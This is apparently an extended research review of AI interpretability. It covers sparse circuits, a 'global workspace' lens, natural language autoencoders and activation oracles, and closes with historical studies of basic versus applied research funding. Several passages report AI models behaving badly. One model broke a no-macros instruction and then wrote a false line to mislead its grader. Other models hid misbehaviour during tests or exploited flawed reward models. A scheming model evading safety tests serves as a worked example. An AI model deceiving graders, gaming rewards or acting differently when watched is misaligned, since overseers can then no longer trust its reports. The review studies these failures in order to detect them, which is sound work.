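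Some early evidence supports this. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect.

The larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever reach the frontier, and hope instead that patterns found in small sparse models will recur in large dense ones. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would limit the whole ambitious programme.

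Gao noted that randomly chosen neurons and connections were generally much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. A more encouraging follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial fraction of all nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

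### Measuring understanding without a practical task

Gao thinks basic research can have good feedback of its own, and he proposes two measures.

The first is feature quality. Someone writes an explanation of when a feature is active, and another person or a model uses only that explanation to predict the feature's activity on new texts. Researchers then run the original model with the predicted values in place of the real ones. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. This test is much stricter than checking whether a label looks plausible. The label "mentions of living rooms" would do badly on French text, because it predicts activity where the SAE feature has none.

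The second is circuit faithfulness, or whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao wants researchers to test this with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs whenever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. According to the explanation of the quotation-mark circuit, only the opening mark's position and type (single or double) matter. So researchers could take the signal for the mark's type from any other program with the same type of mark, and the model should still close the text correctly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they used a weaker test, in which they froze nodes at their average values.

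Gao thinks current measures are far from perfect but that nobody has come close to exhausting them. He says every existing method gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strictest measures researchers can devise, though he does not name those measures or show the results. One likely reason for the zero scores is that small errors multiply when explanations replace a whole model at once. If each of 40 layers kept 90 per cent of the performance that reached it, only about 1.5 per cent would be left at the end.

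If every method scores zero on a measure, researchers cannot use it to tell which method is better. Gao proposes using weaker measures for now and replacing them with stricter ones as methods improve. His measures are therefore useful for comparing circuits, but a funder can learn little from them about how far away full understanding is. He also sees a problem with incentives, since a paper that gets a familiar-looking result under a harder test seems unimpressive, and he wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

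One commenter under the essay doubts that full understanding is possible. An AI contains more detail than a person can hold in mind, and being certain of even one answer about it would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. Networks also "repair" themselves. When researchers remove one component, others may take over its work, which makes the removed component look less important than it was. If the aim is only to be more confident than simpler methods allow, the commenter sees little reason to call the research ambitious rather than pragmatic, but still wants most of it to continue because it may produce new kinds of tools.

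### A shared workspace

Sparse circuits explain small behaviours in small models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), from a group at Anthropic, reports a finding about how large models are organised as a whole. The researchers wanted to know whether language models have something like the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. According to this theory, most of the brain's processing happens in separate specialised systems, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared space that many systems can read. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

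They began by looking for representations that a model could put into words. For each layer, they measured how a tiny change in the activation at one position t would affect the final layer at that position and every later position t′, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_layer(t)

They combined J with the step that turns the final layer into words, which gave them one vector for every token in the model's vocabulary. Adding the vector for "orange" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "orange" at some point. Each vector is already labelled with its token, unlike the entries of an SAE. They call the method the Jacobian lens, and they use "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a few of these vectors, usually 25 at most.

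In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Before it answered, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens. When they swapped the "Soccer" and "Rugby" arrows, the model answered "Rugby". In another, they asked it to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither appeared in its output.

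Because the lens is defined by its effect on words, some link with what a model says is expected. In a stronger test, researchers divided the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. The part inside typically made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the representation's variance. Yet swapping that part put the new answer among the model's top five in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the part outside. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the 5 per cent fell to zero.

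Much of the model's processing does not go through this space. When the researchers asked for the next word of a story set in the past, the model used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when they asked when the story took place. Anthropic reports that a model prevented from using its J-space still speaks fluently and recalls simple facts, but loses its more complex reasoning.

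The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own models. The lens misses concepts that take more than one token to express, and it gives unclear results in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the brain is loose, since a language model has no obvious separate systems competing for the space and no loops that feed information back within a single pass. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, questioned the team while the work was under way, and their questions led to some of the later findings. They know the theory well but are not neutral about it, because they helped develop the version that inspired the research.

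The finding has already had practical uses. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit flawed reward models. Removing words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the J-space sometimes brought out misbehaviour that a model had hidden during tests. The method can also break a steering vector down into words. This could help determine whether the vectors in the Sonnet 4.5 audit represented anything besides being tested, which the audit left open, although most of a vector may lie outside the J-space.

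Gurnee and colleagues also derived a new training method from their account. If a model's silent reasoning uses representations of text it might produce, then changing what it would produce if interrupted should change how it reasons when uninterrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in ordinary conversations, and removing the new concepts from the J-space undid most of the improvement.

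### What task-driven work contributed

This table shows where the evidence on each basic question came from, to test the claim that task-driven projects do not answer such questions along the way.

| Question | From basic work | From task-driven work |
|---|---|---|
| Does each concept have one arrow? | Circles for days and months; meanings that do not add up | Linear probes detect even disguised harmful intent |
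| Is there one correct dictionary? | The uniqueness theorem; features that recur across SAEs; instability between training runs | A "living room" feature that ignored French |
| Do reading and writing a feature use the same direction? | Proof that they need not | Probes that detect well but steer badly |
| How does a model carry out a task? | Circuits in sparse models | A hybrid model suggesting that a base model can already backtrack |
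| Is there a shared space for reasoning? | The J-space experiments | Audits and a training method, used to check the account |

The table favours basic work to some extent, because people who set out to answer a question will appear more often in a list of answers to it. Still, task-driven projects were good at finding facts that a theory of features has to explain, such as the gap between detecting and steering. General explanations came from people who were looking for them, since a task such as comparing probes with SAEs doesn't require a theorem about storage.

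The workspace finding belongs to both basic and task-driven research. The question and the method came from basic research, and practical tasks gave the researchers some of their best evidence for it. They also followed the order Jack Lindsey recommends, with tasks as a final check.

The claim that task-driven work starves basic science is too strong for features, where such work has supplied real evidence, but it holds up better for computation. A team that needs a monitor can stop once a probe works, without finding out which parts of the model produced the signal or what they do with it. If less effort went into basic research, the study of circuits would probably suffer most.

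## Judging whether future tools will need the answers

Task-driven work that slows the study of circuits harms safety only if future tools need what that study would have found. Researchers can't test tools that don't exist yet, but they can examine the reasons for expecting simple tools to fail on future systems and look at current tools that already raise basic scientific questions.

### Gao's case for full understanding

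In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao gives two reasons for trying to understand networks even though less ambitious methods produce results sooner. One is that a model's behaviour often fits several explanations. He illustrates this with two ways of finding a fault in a program. Some programmers make the program print messages as it runs, but each message rules out very little. Others use a debugger, which pauses the program and displays its internal state, and often notice at once that several of their assumptions were wrong.

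An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for a model that might be scheming. Suppose an honest model would pass 99 per cent of safety tests and a scheming one, which recognises most tests, would pass 98 per cent. Each pass improves the odds of honesty by a factor of 0.99/0.98, so improving them tenfold takes about 227 passes in a row. Now suppose an internal sign is present in 90 per cent of scheming models and 10 per cent of honest ones. Failing to find it in a single check would improve the odds by a factor of nine. If the scheming model were as likely to pass each test as the honest one, passing would not change the odds, however many tests were run.

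Gao's other reason is that he expects AGI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that applies to both. Someone who knows why a safety method works can judge which changes would break it, and may get a warning before it fails. Finding the method by trial and error is more like fixing software by toggling settings until the fault disappears. Gao thinks people already know that many pragmatic methods will "definitely break at some point" and are hoping the methods will last long enough.

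A commenter under the essay adds a third argument. Many practical safety methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it, for example by choosing the version of a model in which the signal is weakest. The more people optimise against a signal, the less informative it becomes. If they understood what produced the signal, they could correct the underlying cause, and the signal might also stay informative for longer. The commenter gives this as a reason to expect more from ambitious work in the long run, but cites no experiment.

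All three arguments favour knowing more about what happens inside a model, but they don't show that the knowledge has to be complete. A programmer can use a debugger on one faulty function without understanding the rest of the program.

### Whether a person could grasp the answer

Another commenter thinks full understanding is unattainable, because an AI absorbs more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind. Even a fairly confident answer is hard to get, partly because some attention heads suppress the answer that the rest of the model promotes. But the commenter thinks many ambitious projects are more likely than pragmatic ones to generalise to very different systems. So a person can reject Gao's goal as impossible and still accept his second reason for pursuing it.

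Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, goes further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), where he doubts that models contain mechanisms people can understand. He groups models with the weather and the brain as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another weakly and nonlinearly. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule. Drivers often can't explain why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences affected the choice.

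Hendrycks also argues that any short explanation of an advanced model must leave things out. The model's weights fill terabytes, whereas an explanation a person can work with might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should be able to do the same job. He expects a short explanation to leave out the unusual cases, where accidents are most likely.

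His evidence is the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. Researchers thought they knew what a neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern vanished when they tried a different collection of sentences. A team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks concludes that the field should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

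The argument from size works against a summary of a whole model but is weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, such as the 12-node circuit that closes quotation marks in a sparse model. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, though a circuit can sometimes reveal such cases, as the bracket-counting circuit did with long nested lists.

Hendrycks's comparison with the weather also gives a reason to do basic research. Forecasters don't follow molecules, but they rely on equations from basic physics for how air moves and exchanges heat. His preferred alternative, representation engineering, reads and changes patterns of activity spread across many neurons, and much of it assumes that concepts correspond to directions. So his objection counts against starting with neurons and circuits more than against basic research. Work on how a whole model is organised, such as Anthropic's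 study of a shared workspace, fits his advice fairly well.

### Whether understanding carries over

Partial understanding has been enough so far. Researchers have steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, and others have put probes into Gemini, without a full account of either model. This is good evidence that useful tools can come before full understanding. It is weaker evidence about a future in which researchers must rely on a tool alone to settle a question, because today they can usually check a tool's results against the model's behavior.

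Gao's second argument also depends on understanding outlasting the model it came from, and much interpretability work has not lasted that long. The findings about BERT and Chinchilla failed on new inputs to the same model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes of small models fell almost to chance after the models trained for another 1,500 steps. If further training can make a probe fail, a catalogue of one model's features may be of little use for a system with a different design.

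But the models still contained the information. Dingeto compared the old and new activations for the same inputs and fitted a simple map between them, using a matrix and an offset. The map restored the probes in all nine cases without any newly labelled examples. The old directions were out of date, but a general fact about how directions move during training was enough to find them again. Gao's argument is much stronger for general facts like this than for descriptions of individual models.

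Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the conditions under which a finding should carry over. One of their examples is a kind of SAE trained on pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. It provably recovers any concept that changes separately from the others. If tone always changes along with topic, it recovers a mixture of the two. The guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the model, so a user with a new model can check whether the conditions still hold. That check would give the early warning Gao hopes for, although it may be difficult in practice.

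Such warnings would be less necessary if the first dangerous systems resembled today's. A tool would then have to last for only a few generations of language models, and researchers could refit it for each one. Google DeepMind's advice rests partly on the expectation that the systems will be similar. This is more likely if dangerous systems arrive soon, because designs would have less time to change.

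A tool's results can become hard to interpret even between neighbouring model generations. When steering that had worked on Sonnet 4.5 had little effect on Opus 4.5, researchers could not tell whether the model had improved or the tool had stopped working. Refitting a tool doesn't answer that question, because someone also has to know what a changed reading means.

### Translating activations into text

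The same difficulty has already appeared with tools that describe activations in words. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* presented one such tool to the public as a way of turning Claude's thoughts into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give the technical account in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, which has only the earlier layers of the model, reads those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. They learn in two stages:

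1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many snippets of text and lists what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the lists.
2. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each new activation. A description earns a higher reward if the reconstructor gets closer to the original with it, and reinforcement learning makes similar descriptions more likely. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions.

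The second stage minimises the average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖², where V is the verbaliser and R the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as a share of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction. The first stage typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The first stage, and a penalty for drifting too far during the second, keep the text in ordinary English.

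The method has helped with real audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker early on, before the prompt contained any obvious clue. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English and paired with untranslated replies.

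They also measured how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They used the NLA to describe activations at 50 random positions in each transcript, and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. This counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 sets of test questions, including seven on which the model never said it was being tested. On a blackmail scenario, however, the NLA detected recognition less often than the model openly expressed it.

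In another experiment, AI auditors investigated a version of the hidden-goal model from Samuel Marks's auditing game. Auditors with an NLA could work out why the model misbehaved without seeing its training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. This partly fills a gap left by the original game, in which the losing team had neither the training data nor access to the model's internals. But the NLA's verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held some knowledge of the incriminating documents.

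NLAs also make false claims. When Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. These claims were common, and longer training did not make them much rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry most that the verbaliser, being a capable language model, could draw its own conclusions from an activation and describe structure that isn't there. This weakness is behind yogesh's complaint about NLAs.

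### Asking an activation a question

Activation oracles are closely related to NLAs. A user gives an oracle one or more activations and a question in ordinary language, such as whether the model believes a statement. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on about a million examples with known answers. The oracles had to answer questions about the instructions a model had received, give yes-or-no classifications of a text, and predict the words just before or after the activation. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one high-end chip.

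The researchers then tested the oracles on models with secrets. In one task, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of four auditing tasks, without special preparation for each task. But they often guessed wrongly, and they had not learned to express doubt. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle gives an answer without revealing the mechanism behind it.

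An activation contains a good deal of information about the nearby text, so an oracle may also get the right answer by recovering that text and answering from it. Researchers call this text inversion. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), a language model that saw only the text extracted facts from it as well as or better than activation readers did. Success on such a task is therefore no evidence that a tool has read anything private to the model.

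*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes three tasks on which text inversion can't help, and the oracles did little or no better than chance on all of them. In one, they had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, and they produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was. A similarly titled post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, adds a comparison on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. An ordinary probe scored 0.77 at detecting it, where 0.5 is chance, but the researchers tested the probe on its own training data, which probably inflated the score.

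They blame current training methods and remain optimistic about the general approach. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports improvements from training on better conversations and using activations from several layers and positions. It also warns that text inversion makes progress hard to measure. Better training may well make oracles more accurate, but users would still need another way to tell which answers came from the activation.

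### What would expose an invented reading

An NLA's own training score can't do this. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a description can pick out the right activation and still be wrong about it, just as "the woman in the red coat" can direct a waiter to the right table even if the coat is orange. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar tool that Chalnev developed independently. Its descriptions were good enough to find the matching activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

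Dingeto took an NLA for an open model, changed one claim at a time to something false, and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The full descriptions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2 per cent of the specific claims. The real share is probably higher, because the test misses some claims that matter. In small artificial models where he knew the right answers, he also found verbalisers and reconstructors that had settled on false wording as a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own NLAs, which did almost as well with descriptions that had been paraphrased or translated into French.

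Users have some rules of thumb for judging an NLA's claims. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more often true. But these tests covered only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, so they don't establish how reliable an NLA is when it describes what a model is thinking.

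The same limit applies to efforts to make the descriptions more truthful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had another model reward true claims and penalise false ones near the end of training, which made false claims about the text less common. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first rebuild the original text from an activation, then have a separate model answer questions about the rebuilt text, which users can inspect to see what an answer is based on. This method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best earlier method, but it relies on reconstructing the text and can't confirm a thought that never appeared there.

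To check such a thought, a user needs a way of reading the activation that doesn't depend on the verbaliser. A probe works if the user knows in advance what to look for. Dingeto added a step to a small language model's training to keep chosen content easy to read. A separate probe then rated the verbaliser's true claims about that content above its false ones 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without the extra step. This method needs no general theory of features, but developers have to choose the content beforehand, and the main attraction of an NLA is that it can suggest things nobody thought of.

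The most useful basic result for checking an unexpected claim would be a reliable inventory of what an activation contains. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem is a step towards one. If a model's activations met the theorem's conditions, and researchers could find the one correct dictionary, they could check whether a concept named by the NLA was among the active features. Neither requirement is close to being met for a large chatbot.

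An inventory might still not be enough. Anthropic used an NLA on Claude Mythos Preview after the model broke an instruction not to use macros and then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The NLA described this line as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the work. That claim involves a model, a grader and deception, but a sum of features for those three would be the same if the grader were deceiving the model. The model must represent the difference somehow, and the user would need to know how it does so to confirm the NLA's description.

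The claim also implies that the thought influenced what the model did. A list of active features can't establish that; researchers would have to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in simple cases. In one, Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. This is good evidence that the model had planned the rhyme, and the experiment didn't require a theory of features.

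How much this matters depends on how often a tool reports something that isn't there. In the example of the scheming model, the internal sign was present in 90 per cent of scheming models and 10 per cent of honest ones, so seeing it would raise the odds of scheming ninefold. If the tool reported the sign in 60 per cent of honest models because of false positives, a report would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

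### What behaviour can check

Experimenting on the model is often better than examining its activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that finds odd behaviour, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour goes away. For example, Gemma, an open Google model, misdescribed a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the original names had been causing it. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars.

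They then tested whether activation readers would help another AI predict which edits would change the behaviour. The AI did no better with oracles, NLAs or SAEs than with the transcript alone. This held for both models they studied and for all three families of AI that made the predictions. The readers' outputs usually included the relevant concepts but hardly ever how they were connected. The cause was explicit in the NLA's output for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

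Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they used NLAs to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither a better design nor longer training improved the result much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. If so, no translator could recover it from them, and a prompt experiment would be the right tool. They also consider that an NLA might stop improving on a task because the training doesn't reward the relevant information or because the NLA hasn't yet learned to express it. Which of these explanations is right is a basic question about what activations represent.

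Behavioural checks can also test a translator indirectly. To check whether their readings of test recognition meant anything, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test questions to resemble real requests. The readings became less frequent or stayed the same on all eleven sets. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested also moved the readings in the expected direction. These results are enough to compare one test with another, but not to trust the reading of a single transcript. The researchers also warn that a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean the model is 20 per cent sure.

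The checks also have to change as models improve. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA could reveal things that a small model knew but couldn't report, such as the native language of an essay's author. The small model did better with the NLA's descriptions than with the essays. Claude Opus 4.8 could already work out much of this from the text, so the same test would show little about an NLA for that model. Researchers will need new cases with known answers for each generation of models. The cases they most want involve a capable model that hides its aims, and these are the hardest to collect.

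Prompt experiments work when researchers can recreate the situation and the model behaves in the experiment as it would in real use. A scheming model might not, which is the case Gao has in mind. The claim that robust tools need basic answers is therefore too broad, but it is plausible for tools that have to judge what a model thinks when its behaviour can't settle the matter. Gemini's probe for cyberattack requests is not such a tool, because engineers can test it on requests they have already labelled. An NLA that has to clear a model of scheming would be. A tool is more likely to depend on basic answers if:

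- it reports something that nobody can confirm another way, such as a belief that doesn't affect how the model behaves in tests;
- people act on single readings, and not only on averages or on leads that they go on to check;
- people take it as reassuring when the tool finds nothing;
- it has to explain why the model did something as well as what information the activations contain;
- it must work on a new kind of model before anyone has cases with known answers to test it on;
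- developers use its readings to train or select models, which makes its past accuracy a poor guide.

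## Using the record of basic and applied science funding

A tool for judging what a model thinks may one day depend on a finding that seemed useless when researchers made it. Interpretability is too young to show how often that happens, so people on both sides of the debate appeal to older sciences. Most of them cite anecdotes about famous discoveries. Systematic studies are more informative, but their results conflict.

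### Galileo, Newton and number theory

In Bau's story about Venetian glass, the craftsmen of Murano in 1600 stand for task-driven researchers. They had learned to grind their finest glass into lenses and were selling spectacles. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker, Hans Lipperhey, applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about it in June 1609, built his own, and used Murano glass to raise the magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary because they saw the military value. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was no practical problem to solve, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

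A reader named Davi objected that Galileo was not idly curious, but had struggled for years with the great scientific questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the post to give more context. Copernicus had proposed sixty years earlier that the Earth orbits the Sun, and Galileo found the idea compelling.

The correction brings Galileo closer to what Google DeepMind recommends. He had a definite question, a new instrument and a little-explored subject. He concluded that Jupiter's moons were circling the planet about a week after first seeing them in January 1610, so even a two-week limit would not have stopped him. The story is also about a discovery in astronomy, not better spectacles. Bau wants researchers to ask what thinking is even if the answer has no practical use, and someone can agree without believing that safety tools depend on the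 answer.

In the comments under Google DeepMind's post, Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton and Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before coming up with them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. This is a good argument against requiring researchers to forecast practical benefits. It is a weaker argument against requiring a testable prediction, because Newton's theory predicted the motions of planets and comets long before engineers had much use for it.

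Another commenter replied that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI, and so had helped create the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the field set that goal aside when it turned to deep learning and more legible metrics. He admitted that this answer was not fully satisfactory, since it is easy to find ways a theory fits the past.

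Potts ends *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* with a list of fields that people once considered irrelevant. They include number theory, which later made modern encryption possible, and information theory, which did the same for digital communication. Number theory is the better example of research that seemed irrelevant, because mathematicians had studied prime numbers for more than two thousand years before anyone used them to protect messages on a computer network. Claude Shannon's information theory was also basic research, but it addressed his employer's central problem. He developed it at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, and published it in 1948 as a theory of communication.

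A funder can't use these stories to estimate how often curiosity-driven research proves useful, because people remember them for the research that did. Newton was just as curious about alchemy, and the million or so words he wrote on it led nowhere. A supporter of task-driven work could make an equally selective list, starting with the steam engine, which engineers had improved for over a century before physicists had a satisfactory theory of heat.

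### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense investigated what its research spending had produced. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) is the final report. Teams of specialists studied 20 weapons systems and other major equipment, such as the Polaris missile and the C-141 transport plane. They compared each one with an older system that did roughly the same job, listed what was new, and traced the new parts back to "events", each of which was a novel idea together with the work that first tested it. The teams had about three months for each system and recorded 710 events, all from after the Second World War.

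Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, summarised the results in the journal *Science* in 1967. They classed 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Only 0.3 per cent, or two events, came from scientific research with no use in mind. According to the final report, 61 per cent of the events aimed to meet a specific system requirement. When people did basic research to solve an assigned problem, the results were used in a weapon about nine years later, while the results of some undirected research took 20 years or more.

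These figures alarmed supporters of basic science, but the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering had not meant them to judge its value. The report states that the project "did not examine the role of basic science". It says that someone looking for a smaller amplifier without knowing quantum mechanics would probably not have invented the transistor. It also identifies a benefit that the teams did not count. Engineers learn Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations as students, and this may be one of the main ways undirected research becomes useful.

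The philosopher Karl Kreilkamp, who worked at the National Science Foundation, criticised Project Hindsight for giving every event equal weight. The transistor changed how engineers built computers, and through them nearly every later weapon, but it counted the same as a minor improvement to a fuse. Hindsight's staff acknowledged that some events mattered more than others, but they did not weight them.

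The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. The study covers the histories of five civilian innovations, some going back to the 1850s: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a way of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas). It classes about 70 per cent of the events in these histories as "nonmission" research, done for the sake of knowledge. The history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, includes work on telephones, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and ends with the first commercial use in the early 1950s.

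Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study went. According to TRACES, about 70 per cent of nonmission events had already happened 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 per cent of mission-oriented ones. Hindsight's teams looked back only about 20 years, so they would have missed most of the nonmission events. Out of every 100 events in TRACES, roughly 70 were nonmission research, 20 were mission-oriented research and 10 were development. A 20-year limit would leave about 21 of the 70 and 12 of the 20. If all the development work was recent, nonmission research would make up 21 of the remaining 43 events, or just under half.

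That is still far more than 0.3 per cent, so the time limit can't be the whole explanation. The two studies also traced different things:

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 military systems, compared with their predecessors | 5 new civilian technologies |
| Earliest work counted | After 1945 | From the 1850s |
| End of the tracing | Through development of the system | First introduction of the technology |
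| Classification | Detailed common categories | Largely left to each team |
| Sponsor | Main funder of military research | Main funder of basic research |

Each study reached the conclusion that suited its sponsor. TRACES is weak evidence for any exact percentage because it covers only five cases and left so much to each team's judgement. Hindsight has more cases, but nearly all of them are improved versions of something that already existed. Its events became rarer towards the early end of its 20-year window, which suggests that looking back a little further would have added few. To find many more, the teams would probably have had to go all the way back to the science behind the first missiles and radars.

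So the two results may both be roughly right, for different kinds of technology. People improve existing tools mostly with recent, targeted work, while new kinds of tools draw more on older research that had another purpose or none. A better probe for spotting cyberattack requests would be an improvement to an existing tool. A tool that could show that a model isn't scheming would be new, so we can learn little about what it will require from the record of weapons upgrades.

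Hindsight also has evidence on whether people notice gaps in their knowledge in time. In at least three cases, including the Lance missile, officials approved development after being told, wrongly, that the necessary knowledge was already available. About 41 per cent of the events for Lance, and 60 per cent of those for the Minuteman II missile, happened after development had begun. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering blames overoptimistic extrapolation by engineers, whose experience was a poor guide to more advanced systems. This should worry anyone who expects to see a need for basic answers well in advance. But the engineers found the missing knowledge in time to finish, which gives some support to Google DeepMind's view that some questions can wait. Most of what they had to find, though, was technology rather than an explanation of something nobody understood.

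### Medical research

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps applied a similar method to medicine in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). They asked physicians to choose the most important recent advances in treating heart and lung diseases, and took the top ten, which included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With the help of consultants, they picked 529 papers, from thousands, that had been essential to these advances. The scientists behind 41 per cent of the 529 papers had no clinical purpose at the time.

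Comroe and Dripps counted any study of a biological mechanism as basic research, even if a disease had prompted it, and so classed about 62 per cent of the papers as basic. At least a fifth of the papers must therefore have been basic research by people with a clinical problem in mind. Which percentage people quote from the study depends on whether they take "basic" to mean work without a practical aim or work that explains how something functions. The word is ambiguous in the same way in the debate about interpretability.

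Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason re-examined the study in 2003 and judged it "not repeatable, reliable or valid". Its choice of 529 papers depended on the judgement of two men who wanted more support for basic science. Grant and colleagues used citations to trace advances in the intensive care of newborn babies, and found that between 2 and 21 per cent of the underlying research was basic, depending on the method. They studied a different branch of medicine and classified papers differently, so the true figure for heart and lung disease could still be high. But a result that can fall from 62 per cent to 2 when researchers change the method is of little use for dividing a budget.

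All these studies start with successes and work backwards, as do attempts to trace the lineage of interpretability tools. In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat instead started with the grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had awarded over 27 years, more than 365,000 of them, and traced what each one led to. About 10 per cent led directly to a patent, while about 30 per cent produced a paper that a later patent cited. Counting only the grant holders' own patents would have missed most of the grants' influence.

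Li and colleagues also compared grants for basic research with grants aimed at particular diseases, and found no systematic difference in how likely a patent was to cite the results. This is better evidence for basic research than any list of famous discoveries, because it includes the grants whose results no patent cited. It also suggests that a funder who picked only projects with an obvious application would not have ended up with more applications.

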